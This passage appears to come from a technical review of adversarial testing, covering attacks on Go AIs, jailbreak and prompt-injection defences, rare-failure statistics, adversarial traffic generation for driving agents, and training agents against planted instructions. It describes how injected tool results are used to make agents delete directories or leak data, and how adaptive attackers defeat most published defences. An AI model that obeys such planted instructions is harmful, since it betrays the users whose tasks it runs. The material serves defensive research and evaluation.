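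Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove such weaknesses. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and each adversary usually beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. The final version would therefore have looked robust if tested only against past adversaries. However, the last adversary, trained against that version, still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than the 64 or so that are enough for superhuman play.

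### A new attacker for the finished agent

A stricter test freezes the finished agent and trains a new attacker to defeat it. Tseng and colleagues started their attacker from an early version of the original adversary and gave it no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. With less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, the new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. It won only 4% at 4,096 positions, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection.

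KataGo's developer had separately added examples of the original attack to the program's training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new program, raising the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%.

These results are discouraging because Go should be an easy case. KataGo plays far better than any human, and its opponent can make only legal moves. However, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. The obstacle was finding those attacks, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

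Defences for language models have failed the same test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers raised the rate above 90% for most of them:

- Two defences that add instructions to the model's prompt had rates as low as 1% against a fixed set of attacks, and over 95% against an adaptive attacker.
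- For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four detectors, which try to filter out malicious text, failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth failed 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise. In their view, adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only if it searches for new attacks as the model learns, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. They gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some cases, access to a detector's confidence scores. Their results therefore show that these defences can be broken, but not what resources a real attacker would need.

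Testing with a new attacker can still miss weaknesses. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated attacker succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

By autumn 2026, human attacks had become a less demanding test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These were existing attacks reused on new models, so they again formed a fixed set. A more capable automated attacker could still reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust in public tests. Every target model became significantly less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

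Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without their usual additional safeguards. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so the test measured whether a model ignores an outsider's instructions, not whether it recognises harm. A model that fails might still refuse a dangerous request, but the researchers reply that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

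Most developers keep their strongest attackers private to prevent misuse, which makes their results difficult to compare. A low attack success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker's abilities and budget. *AutoDojo* (2026) partly solves this problem with a benchmark that searches for new attacks against whatever defence it is testing. If developers train a detector on those attacks, the benchmark searches again. The most robust systems in its tests restricted where the inputs to an agent's tools could come from, instead of trying to detect malicious text.

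### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The chance of at least one success passes 50% after about 1,390 attempts and reaches 95% after about 6,000. An attacker who can automate the attempts may easily make that many.

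This formula can overstate an attacker's success when some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. *The Great Pretender* (2026) allows for this by giving each request its own success probability and treating attempts as independent only within a request. For example, suppose the attack succeeds 5% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. The average is still 0.05%, but after 1,000 attempts in every scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only 1% of them, not the 39% given by the formula, although success is almost certain against users in the vulnerable scenario.

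An adaptive attacker causes the opposite error because it learns from its failures. If its chance of success rises steadily from 0.05% to 0.5% over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94%. Attempts are also dependent if the agent always responds to the same input in the same way, because repeating a failed attack then doesn't raise the chance of success. A defender can also make attempts dependent by blocking an attacker after several failures.

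Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repeating a request. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the small language model Llama 2. In a baseline test, an evaluator based on another language model found no harmful answers. When they collected 100 responses to each request, the same evaluator found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

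Some of that increase may be due to evaluation errors, which also accumulate over repeated attempts. If an evaluator wrongly classified 0.5% of safe responses as harmful, it would count 39% of requests as failures after 100 responses each, even if every response was safe. Nguyen and colleagues saw incoherent and unrelated answers among the responses, and a cruder evaluator that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures. Tests with many attempts therefore need a more accurate evaluator than tests with one.

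### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be 0.3%. An agent with a true rate of 0.05% has a 61% chance of passing the same test. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.05% takes about 6,000 runs without a failure.

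The numbers are far larger for fatal crashes. A driving system would need to go about 294 million miles without a death, three times the average distance between deaths, to show that it is at least as safe as the United States average. The hundred-car test fleet from the first section would need almost 200 years to drive that far.

The 3/n rule, like the earlier confidence interval for cut-ins, applies only to the conditions of the test. An adaptive attacker uses what it has learned to choose its next attempt, so there may be no fixed failure rate to bound.

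Some methods estimate failure rates too low to measure directly in a test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but such forecasts depend on the trend continuing beyond the data.

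### Testing rare events faster

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in a test, then corrects the result for the change. Let P(x) be the natural probability of a run x and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. With n runs, the estimate of the crash rate is:

(1/n) × the sum of P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that end in a crash

Suppose another car cuts in once in 1,000 runs, and the agent crashes in 1% of cut-ins. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000, and 100,000 ordinary runs would produce one crash on average. If the simulator is set so that half of the runs contain a cut-in, the same number of runs produces about 500 crashes. To correct for the more frequent cut-ins, each crash counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, so the total is 1 and the estimate is still one in 100,000. This estimate is much more reliable because it is based on 500 crashes instead of one.

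The correction is unbiased only if the altered simulator can produce every kind of crash that could happen naturally. If it makes one kind much rarer than in real traffic, most tests will miss it, and each occurrence will receive a very large weight.

With many vehicles on the road, the hard part is deciding which of them should do something dangerous, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make these decisions. They trained it only on critical moments, removing all others from the data and connecting the remaining ones directly. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

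On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence took 190 million runs with ordinary testing and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, but the weighted estimate matched the crash rate in natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two closed tracks, one a motorway and the other a set of urban streets. The car physically drove on the tracks, but the surrounding traffic was simulated and fed to its software. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, whereas ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each track. The method therefore reduced the number of tests needed for that precision by a factor of more than 100,000.

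Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They combine accelerated traffic with a separate test of known situations, similar to a driving test. The accelerated traffic measures the overall crash rate and can reveal unexpected failures, while the separate test checks basic skills at several levels of risk.

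In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same researchers applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of 14 skill tests. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, its estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers had first checked that simulated human drivers in natural traffic crashed about as often as real ones. They gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles, so the result excludes crashes caused by faulty perception.

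Ordinary simulation would also have revealed the problem quickly, since the system crashed once every few hundred miles. Accelerated testing is more valuable for systems that rarely fail. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system in a motorway cut-in scenario and found failures where ordinary random testing had found none.

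Importance sampling can also estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model to make the output more common, then weight the results by how likely the original model was to produce them. In the tests that were easiest to check, the events were appearances of chosen pieces of text, with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion. For these, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of ordinary sampling. The estimates were rough, with typical upper errors of about a factor of 16 on the smaller model. The experiments used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the same gain can't yet be assumed for a large agent that performs long tasks.

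### Robust or merely timid

A car that stays parked and a web agent that refuses every task would both do well in a test that counts only crashes or successful attacks. Less extreme caution can also improve such a score, as with the driving student that waited at junctions and timed out in 18% of runs.

Autoware was often too cautious in the skill tests it passed. Liu and colleagues found that it over-reacted in 81% of cases when a car cut in, and that in 71% of cases it waited several seconds to move after a pedestrian had left a crossing. In the traffic simulation, it once stopped at a green light and blocked the road because it expected a car facing a red light to keep going. It still had a high crash rate, so such caution does not guarantee safety. An unnecessary stop can also cause a crash with the vehicle behind, which can't be detected in a test that has no traffic behind the car.

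Language-model defences can have the same problem when they block harmless content. Nasr and colleagues note that detectors already had a higher false-alarm rate than other defences, and could catch more of the successful attacks only by raising it further.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) counts attacks only in runs where the agent completed the user's task, which is one way to expose timidity. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks under attack, and attacks succeed only in runs where the agent also completes its task.

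| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80 | 10 |
| Successful attacks | 8 | 4 |
| Attack success rate, all runs | 8% | 4% |
| Attack success rate, completed tasks | 10% | 40% |
| Tasks completed without a successful attack | 72 | 6 |

Agent B has half the overall attack success rate, but only because it rarely completes a task. When it does, it is four times as vulnerable. In *SkillSafetyBench*'s own tests, attack success remained substantial among completed tasks, so failure to complete tasks did not explain the overall results.

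This conditional rate leaves out any run in which the attack makes the agent abandon the user's task, even though the attack succeeded. The measure in the last row of the table avoids this problem because it counts a run as a success only if the agent completes the user's task and resists the attack.

Developers should also report performance without any attack, since adversarial training may have reduced an agent's general ability, or the agent may behave differently outside test conditions it recognises. For a driving agent, they should report journey times, completed trips and unnecessary stops alongside the crash rate. If one agent has half as many crashes as another but completes half as many trips, both have the same number of crashes per completed trip.

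## Generating dangerous traffic that a good driver could survive

A driving agent needs to train in traffic that is dangerous but survivable. Most recent methods try to produce it by altering recordings of real traffic, usually one vehicle at a time.

### From a recorded scene to a dangerous one

One round of training has five steps. The details below come from AlignADV, Mei and colleagues' method, but the other methods in this section use nearly the same set-up.

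1. The program picks a nine-second scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of real traffic recordings.
2. It chooses a nearby vehicle to act as the adversary.
3. It gives that vehicle a new path. A neural network that forecasts traffic takes in the first second of the scene and proposes 32 paths for the other eight, and the program selects a dangerous one.
4. The agent drives through the altered scene in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. The run ends early if the agent crashes or leaves the road.
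5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent's policy, and the next round begins. Training lasts for a million simulated steps of a tenth of a second, or about 28 hours of driving.

Only one vehicle's path changes, so the road layout and starting positions stay real, but the adversary cannot add a lorry or put a pedestrian behind a parked van.

### Three ways to find a dangerous path

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, describe the third step as an optimisation problem:

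maximise over δ: J(x + δ), where x + δ must be a valid path

Here x is the vehicle's recorded path, δ is a change to it, and J scores the result, for example by how likely it is to cause a crash. Methods differ in how they search for δ.

- Trajectory optimisation changes the path in small steps, each in the direction that most increases J. Many versions need a mathematical model of how the vehicles move.
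- Reinforcement learning trains an adversary by trial and error. GOOSE, for example, repeatedly shifts the control points of a curve that describes the path and observes what happens in each run. Such adversaries often find unrealistic ways to earn their reward.
- Generative models learn what real traffic looks like and then produce new paths. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and the score J can steer each step towards danger. Nie and colleagues consider diffusion too slow for producing fresh traffic during training. A faster option is to sample a few dozen paths from a forecasting network and choose among them.

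CAT (closed-loop adversarial training, 2023) takes this faster option, and later studies use it as their standard comparison. According to *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025), CAT keeps the agent's five most recent drives through each scene and compares every candidate path with them. It selects the path that would have hit the agent in the most drives and at the earliest moment. If none would have hit the agent, it selects the one that comes closest. The share of altered scenes grows during training.

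This selection needs no extra simulation, but it assumes that the agent will drive as it did before, and that assumption often fails. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces ADV-0, reports that CAT's paths hit a car repeating its recorded drive in 90% of scenes. A trained agent, which could brake or steer away, crashed in only 37%. The same agent crashed in 17% of the unaltered scenes and in 14% after GOOSE altered them, so GOOSE's attacks made the traffic no more dangerous for it.

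### ADV-0: attacking the agent's own return

CAT looks only for collisions, but the agent's reward also depends on making progress and staying on the road. ADV-0 removes this mismatch by making the adversary's goal the negative of the agent's return. Apart from a small speed bonus, the agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and 10 for arriving, and loses 10 for crashing or leaving the road. If the agent crashes 10 metres before its destination, it ends up 30 points short of a completed drive. If the adversary permanently blocks it there instead, it ends up 20 points short, a loss that an adversary looking only for collisions would ignore.

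The adversary learns in four steps:

1. The forecasting network, now called the generator, proposes 32 paths for a scene.
2. A cheap proxy estimates the agent's return for each path. Like CAT, it lays the path over the agent's five most recent drives. It then uses plain geometry to work out where the vehicles would overlap and how far the agent would have got.
3. The program forms pairs of clearly different paths whose estimated returns are more than 5 points apart. In each pair, it marks the path with the lower return as preferred.
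4. Preference learning makes the generator more likely to produce the preferred paths.

The fourth step borrows a formula from the training of language models, called direct preference optimisation. For a preferred path w and a rejected path l, the generator minimises:

−log σ( τ [ log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l)) ] )

G is the probability that the current generator assigns to a path, G₀ is the probability that the original network assigned to it, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when w gains probability relative to l. Because G₀ stays fixed, the loss also discourages the generator from moving far from ordinary traffic. In theory, the best solution is the same exponential weighting by return that the KL-penalised adversary uses, where τ is again the temperature.

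During training, the program picks one of the 32 paths using the same exponential weighting. A temperature of 0.1 worked best. Always taking the most damaging path gave worse results, probably because it overwhelmed the agent early on. At a temperature of 5, the choice was almost random, and the attacks no longer exposed weaknesses consistently.

Like CAT's selection rule, the proxy wrongly assumes that the agent will repeat a recent drive whatever the other vehicle does. To measure the effect, ADV-0's developers simulated 12,800 candidate paths against the current agent. The proxy picked the most damaging of the 32 paths 61% of the time. The agent's average return was 29.9 against the proxy's choices, 27.6 against the most damaging paths and 43.2 against random ones, so the proxy's choices were nearly as damaging as the worst available. A version that scored only collisions caused more crashes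 (57% of runs against 51%) but far fewer failures of other kinds (8% against 21%), and the agent's average return was higher, at 34.6.

The preference pairs also have to be updated as the agent learns. In one experiment, the developers built the pairs using the untrained agent and never refreshed them. The resulting agent crashed in 37.8% of test runs, compared with 34.4% for training on unaltered recordings and 25.5% for training with refreshed pairs.

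### ADV-0's crash and near-miss rates

The main experiment trained agents on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others, using six learning algorithms with five training runs for each. The table gives the average share of test runs that ended in a crash. SAGE is the method of Nie and colleagues, and the rule-based adversary follows a hand-written strategy.

| Test traffic | Trained with ADV-0 | Trained with CAT | Trained on recordings only |
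|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 15.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| ADV-0 | 28.9% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| CAT | 27.1% | 31.3% | 36.8% |
| SAGE | 26.3% | 30.7% | 33.9% |
| Rule-based adversary | 21.7% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Average | 24.0% | 27.9% | 32.0% |

ADV-0 comes first in every row, including those with adversaries it did not train against. Its agents completed 71% of their routes on average, compared with 68% for CAT and 64% for recordings only, so they did not become safer by driving less. Without preference learning, ADV-0's average crash rate was 25.8%. About half of its lead over CAT therefore comes from the adversary's new goal and sampling, and the rest from updating the generator.

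The rule-based adversary was the most effective attacker in the earlier comparison, where it made a trained agent crash in 70% of scenes. But agents trained against it still crashed in 28.7% of test runs on average, slightly more than agents trained with CAT, so training against a stronger attacker does not necessarily produce a safer agent.

The results with TD3, the learning algorithm that Mei and colleagues use, are an exception to the averages. The ADV-0 agent crashed in 18.7% of unaltered scenes, compared with 16.0% for the CAT agent, but it was safer than the CAT agent in all four kinds of altered traffic.

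All these crash rates are very high. A rate of 15.9% in nine-second scenes is about one crash per minute of driving, even in traffic that had not been made more dangerous. When Stoler and colleagues had a simulated car repeat the human's recorded drive in 100 such scenes, it arrived safely every time.

ADV-0 also tested agents on real events, drawn from a search of 500 new recorded segments for four kinds of high-risk scene: vehicles less than 0.4 seconds from colliding, vehicles crossing the same point within a second of each other, very hard braking or jerky driving, and unusual patterns of movement. The agents drove through these scenes in MetaDrive. When surrounding vehicles reacted to the agent, the near-miss rate was about 63% for agents trained with ADV-0, 83% for those trained with CAT and 90% for those trained only on recordings. When the other vehicles followed their recorded paths,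 the rates were 61%, 75% and 85%.

The near-miss rates count runs in which the agent came within a second of a collision, or within half a metre of another road user, without hitting anything. An agent could therefore lower its rate by crashing more often, and the results for these scenes include no crash rate. Other measures suggest that the improvement is real. For example, the ADV-0 agents spent 34% of the time in positions from which only very hard braking could have prevented a collision, compared with 45% for CAT and 70% for recordings only. The sample is small, however, with only 16 scenes (3.2% of the segments) in the smallest category. The traffic came from real roads, but the agents met it only in a simulator.

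### Crashes that nobody could avoid

ADV-0 does not check whether the agent could have escaped an attack. Mei and colleagues show examples from an unconstrained generator in which a car in the next lane drives straight into the agent's side. The agent crashes whatever it does, so it learns nothing about avoiding accidents.

Such attacks can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose that a completed drive earns 20 points and a crash loses 10. An agent that creeps along avoids the crash because the attacking car passes in front of it, but it covers only 60% of the route before the scene ends, so it earns 12 points. If a share q of training scenes contains an attack that always hits an agent driving at normal speed, normal driving earns 20 − 30q points on average. Creeping therefore scores higher once q exceeds about 27%. If real drivers never behave like the attacker, an agent that has learned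 to creep scores 8 points less on every real trip for no benefit.

Attacks that are too aggressive can make an agent timid, but the evidence that CAT does so is mixed. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, agents trained with CAT averaged 6.85 metres per second in adversarial traffic, 22% slower than agents trained on recordings only, and completed 58% of the route, compared with 62%. Agents trained against a rule-based adversary were slower still, at 5.99 metres per second, and completed 50% of the route. In the ADV-0 and AlignADV experiments, however, CAT agents completed slightly more of their routes than agents trained on recordings only.

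Mei and colleagues point out that a path can be perfectly reasonable for the vehicle that follows it and still leave the agent no way to avoid a collision, so making the other driver's behaviour more plausible is not enough. For example, it is fairly common for a driver to change lanes without looking, and a car in the blind spot may have no time to react.

### AlignADV: attacks with a way out

AlignADV adds a solvability constraint to the adversary's task. For an altered scene φ, the adversary has to:

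minimise J(π, φ), subject to: the maximum over π′ of J(π′, φ) ≥ δ

J is the return, π is the current agent's policy, π′ is any possible policy, and δ is a minimum safe return. The constraint requires that at least one policy can get through safely.

Nobody can test every policy, so Mei and colleagues use a single expert driver to judge whether a scene is solvable. The expert follows hand-written rules, perceives everything perfectly and knows the future path of every other vehicle. It brakes hard if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a vehicle is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The route requirement rules out scenes that a driver could survive only by staying parked.

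The test may wrongly count a scene as survivable because the expert knows what the other driver is about to do, which no real driver could know. The expert also keeps to its planned lane, so it fails in some scenes that a driver could have survived by swerving.

AlignADV then tunes the generator with the same preference formula as ADV-0 but different preferences. In each pair, the preferred path is one the expert survived and the rejected path is one it did not. If the expert failed against all 32 paths, the preferred paths are those that let the expert get further along the route. If the expert survived them all, AlignADV leaves the scene out.

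Tuning cut the number of unsolvable generated scenes from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The original unsolvable share of about 4% applies to all the paths the generator proposed, and averages more than one in every 32. An adversary that picks the most dangerous path may choose an unsolvable one much more often than chance would suggest. Tuning did not make the traffic milder by the usual measure, the average shortest time to a collision, which was 0.58 seconds both before and after. The paths also stayed about as varied.

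### Predicting which scenes the agent will fail

The second part of AlignADV decides which scenes the agent practises. Testing the agent in every scene after each update would take too much computation, so a separate network predicts its chance of success from three kinds of information:

- A "behavioural fingerprint" records the acceleration and steering that the agent would choose in 149 fixed situations. This describes how the agent currently drives.
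- The program also takes 20 moments from an earlier version's drive through the scene, including the most dangerous ones, and records what the current agent would do in each.
- For those moments, the agent's own value networks and those of two fully trained agents estimate the future return.

The predictor was right in about 73% of cases. Curriculum sampling depends most on the scenes where the predictor is most confident that the agent will fail. Among the most confident tenth of its failure predictions, 88.5% were correct.

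AlignADV samples each scene in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of success. This is the worst-case score from the earlier comparison with learnability. AlignADV therefore relies on the solvability filter to keep impossible scenes out. Even with the filter, the agent may spend much of its training on scenes that an expert can solve but that are far beyond its own ability.

The table compares the full method with simpler versions on 98 scenes the agents had not trained on. The version in the third row uses solvable attacks but picks scenes at random.

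| Training | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Full AlignADV | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

Solvable attacks alone lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by 1.2 percentage points compared with CAT, which is less than the variation between training runs. Adding the predictor lowered it by another 3 points. Choosing scenes by a fixed difficulty score gave a crash rate of 14.7%, and choosing them by the agent's past results gave 14.9%, both about the same as random choice. In adversarial traffic, solvable attacks made a larger difference than the predictor. The full method improved both safety and route completion, so its agents did not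 become overly cautious, but they still crashed in nearly a third of the adversarial scenes.

AlignADV's reduction of up to 40.6% in training steps depends on the chosen crash-rate threshold. Mei and colleagues counted the steps until the crash rate in ordinary traffic fell below 16%, which took about 564,000 steps with AlignADV and about 950,000 with CAT. CAT's final rate was 15.95%, so it only just met the threshold near the end of training, and a slightly different threshold could have given a very different reduction. In adversarial traffic, with a threshold of 36%, the reduction was 30.9%. Neither figure includes the simulation needed beforehand to label solvable paths and train the predictor.

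### Adjustable attacks, reactive adversaries and real crashes

SAGE lets developers set the intensity of an attack without retraining the generator. Nie and colleagues tune two copies of the forecasting network, one mainly for causing collisions and the other mainly for realism. They then mix the two sets of network weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_realistic + λ θ_adversarial

The generator produces fairly normal traffic at λ = 0 and its most aggressive traffic at λ = 1. During training, a schedule raises both λ and the share of scenes that contain an attack.

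SAGE treats the road map as a hard constraint. In its preference pairs, any path that respects the map is preferred to any path that violates it, however dangerous the violating path is. At full intensity, SAGE's penalty for crossing lines was 1.1, compared with 9.1 for CAT. Its attacks on a trained agent succeeded almost as often, at 28% compared with 30% for CAT.

In SAGE's traffic, agents trained with SAGE crashed in 31% of runs and agents trained with CAT in 37%. In CAT's traffic, CAT agents did slightly better than SAGE agents, crashing in 29.8% of runs compared with 30.7%. Against the rule-based adversary, agents trained with it crashed least, at 29.3%, followed by SAGE agents at 33.4% and CAT agents at 38.9%. In each kind of traffic, the agents trained in it crashed least, but SAGE agents' performance dropped the least in other traffic.

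SEAL, by Stoler and colleagues, uses an adversary that reacts to the agent. In CAT, the other vehicle follows its chosen path to the end, even if the agent has braked or moved over. SEAL's adversary follows a chosen path at first, then switches to a learned policy shortly before the moment of greatest danger. This policy combines one-second manoeuvres, such as cutting in or braking hard. The researchers call these manoeuvres human-like, although the examples used to train the policy came from a rule-based driver in the simulator. SEAL also selects the initial path differently, using a network that predicts both how close the vehicles will come and how far the attack will push the agent off its usual course, so an attack that only forces a swerve can still score well.

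The most informative test used 100 recordings of unusually risky real traffic, with no adversary. Agents trained with CAT crashed in 38% of them, as did agents trained without an adversary, but the CAT agents succeeded less often (24% compared with 28%). Agents trained with SEAL crashed in 29% and succeeded in 38%. CAT agents had learned to avoid CAT's attacks, but often by leaving the road, which they did in 40% of runs in CAT's own traffic.

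*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025), short for real-world crash grounding, selects attacks that resemble dangerous driving on real roads. The researchers started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents, removed poor footage and unavoidable collisions, and used image-recognition software to extract the vehicles' paths from the remaining crashes, about 144 in all. They first trained a network on recordings of everyday driving to place similar behaviour close together and to separate safe from unsafe behaviour, then refined it with the crash data. To choose an attack, RCG takes the six of 32 candidate paths that come closest to the agent's recent drives, then picks the one most like known unsafe behaviour.

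This selection rule can replace the one in CAT or SEAL. It raised the average success rate across seven kinds of test traffic from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. The researchers report an average relative improvement of 9.2%. Crash rates hardly changed (from 28.5% to 28.6% with CAT, and from 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL). Nearly all the gain came from agents leaving the road less often, so RCG mainly reduced bad reactions to danger. The real crash data did contribute, because the success rate with SEAL was only 38.4% without it.

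The same experiments make SEAL's advantage look less certain. On the risky real recordings, the average success rate was 36.5% for SEAL, 29.5% for CAT and 29.0% without an adversary, but results for SEAL and CAT varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs.

### How each method keeps traffic realistic

All six methods start from a forecasting network that has learned from real traffic. They differ in what else limits the adversary.

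| Method | Further limit on the adversary | Does it react to the agent? | Check for a way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | None | No | None |
| ADV-0 | Cost for moving away from the original network | No | None |
| AlignADV | Cost for moving away from the original network | No | Expert driver attempts the scene |
| SAGE | Road-map rules and a realism score | No | None |
| SEAL | Manoeuvres learned from simulated drivers | Yes | None |
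| RCG | Similarity to real unsafe driving | Only when combined with SEAL | Unavoidable crashes left out of its examples |

Starting from a forecasting network is a weak safeguard against odd paths. Among 32 plausible paths, a few are usually odd, and a search for collisions tends to find them. Nie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that spins on the spot to hit the agent. Penalising departures from the original network makes odd paths rarer but doesn't rule them out, and a map rule excludes only the kinds of error its developers anticipated. RCG's examples come from real accidents, but 144 crashes cover few of the ways drivers fail.

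Like traffic replayed from a recording, an adversary on a fixed path does not react and can hit an agent that a real driver would have braked or steered to avoid. AlignADV's expert faces the same unreacting vehicle, so AlignADV's test may reject scenes that a driver could survive on a real road.

Measures of realism do not always agree. At full intensity, SAGE has a lower penalty than CAT for unnatural behaviour (1.4 compared with 8.9), but its speeds and accelerations differ more from those of real traffic than CAT's. Nie and colleagues interpret this to mean that SAGE finds rare but coherent behaviour. That is plausible, since dangerous driving should look different from average driving, but it means that statistical distance from ordinary traffic cannot distinguish realistic attacks from unrealistic ones.

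Researchers at Tongji University and Hong Kong Polytechnic University developed ADV-0, AlignADV and SAGE, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed SEAL and RCG. They tested all five in the same simulator, MetaDrive, with Waymo recordings, and gave the agents simplified sensor data instead of camera images. If MetaDrive misrepresents how cars brake or how other drivers respond, all the results could be wrong in the same direction.

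## Training software agents to resist planted instructions

Agents that browse the web or read email also need practice in dangerous situations that they can still handle safely. Researchers create these situations by altering ordinary tasks, much as they alter recorded traffic for driving agents.

### From an ordinary task to an adversarial one

AI companies already train agents on large collections of tasks, such as finding a document or repairing a program, to make them more capable. *GPT-Red* describes how OpenAI turns these tasks into adversarial scenarios. The agent works normally until it requests something from outside, such as an email or a web page. The software running the scenario then pauses the agent and lets an attacker edit that one item. The attacker has its own goal, such as making the agent delete a directory or send out simulated private data. The agent then resumes and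 reads the edited item. At the end, the software checks whether the attacker achieved its goal and whether the agent completed the user's task. The adversarial scenarios are therefore as varied as the developer's existing tasks, and every new task can provide more of them.

The second check matters because refusal is usually the wrong response to a planted instruction. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the agent can simply refuse. With a planted instruction, the user has done nothing wrong, and the edited item may also contain information the agent needs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a reward that combines the two checks:

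reward = C × (1 − S)

C is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent obeys the attacker in 10% of runs, completes the task safely in 70% and fails harmlessly in the other 20%. If the reward counted only resistance, this agent would average 0.9, and an agent that refused every task would get 1. With the combined reward, the first agent averages 0.7 and the second gets 0. Training also includes tasks without an attack, where the reward is C.

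### From fixed attacks to attackers that learn

The first defences of this kind trained models on fixed attacks built from templates. StruQ, published in 2025, puts untrusted data in a separate type of message and trains the model to respond as if the planted instruction were absent. SecAlign, from the same year, trains the model to prefer a response to the user's task over a response to the planted instruction.

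This approach is weak against adaptive attackers. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the method from Meta-SecAlign, a later version for agents, to train Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model. Fixed attacks then succeeded in 2.9% of cases, but an adaptive attacker with up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in 93.7%. Nasr and colleagues had found the same pattern across other defences.

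Testing defences only on fixed attacks can also put them in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to treat an input with an injection like the same input without one. Output training teaches the model to give the same output, while activation training teaches it to have the same internal activations just before it starts to answer. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. The order reversed when an attacker was trained on each defended model, with 57.4% of attacks succeeding after output training and 37.0% after activation training.

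An attacker that learns during training should expose more weaknesses. Zizhao Wang and colleagues introduced ARLAS in 2025. It alternates between training an attacker and training the agent, and rewards the agent for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. According to Chen and colleagues, the reported security gain from ARLAS was only about 1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, even against weak fixed attacks.

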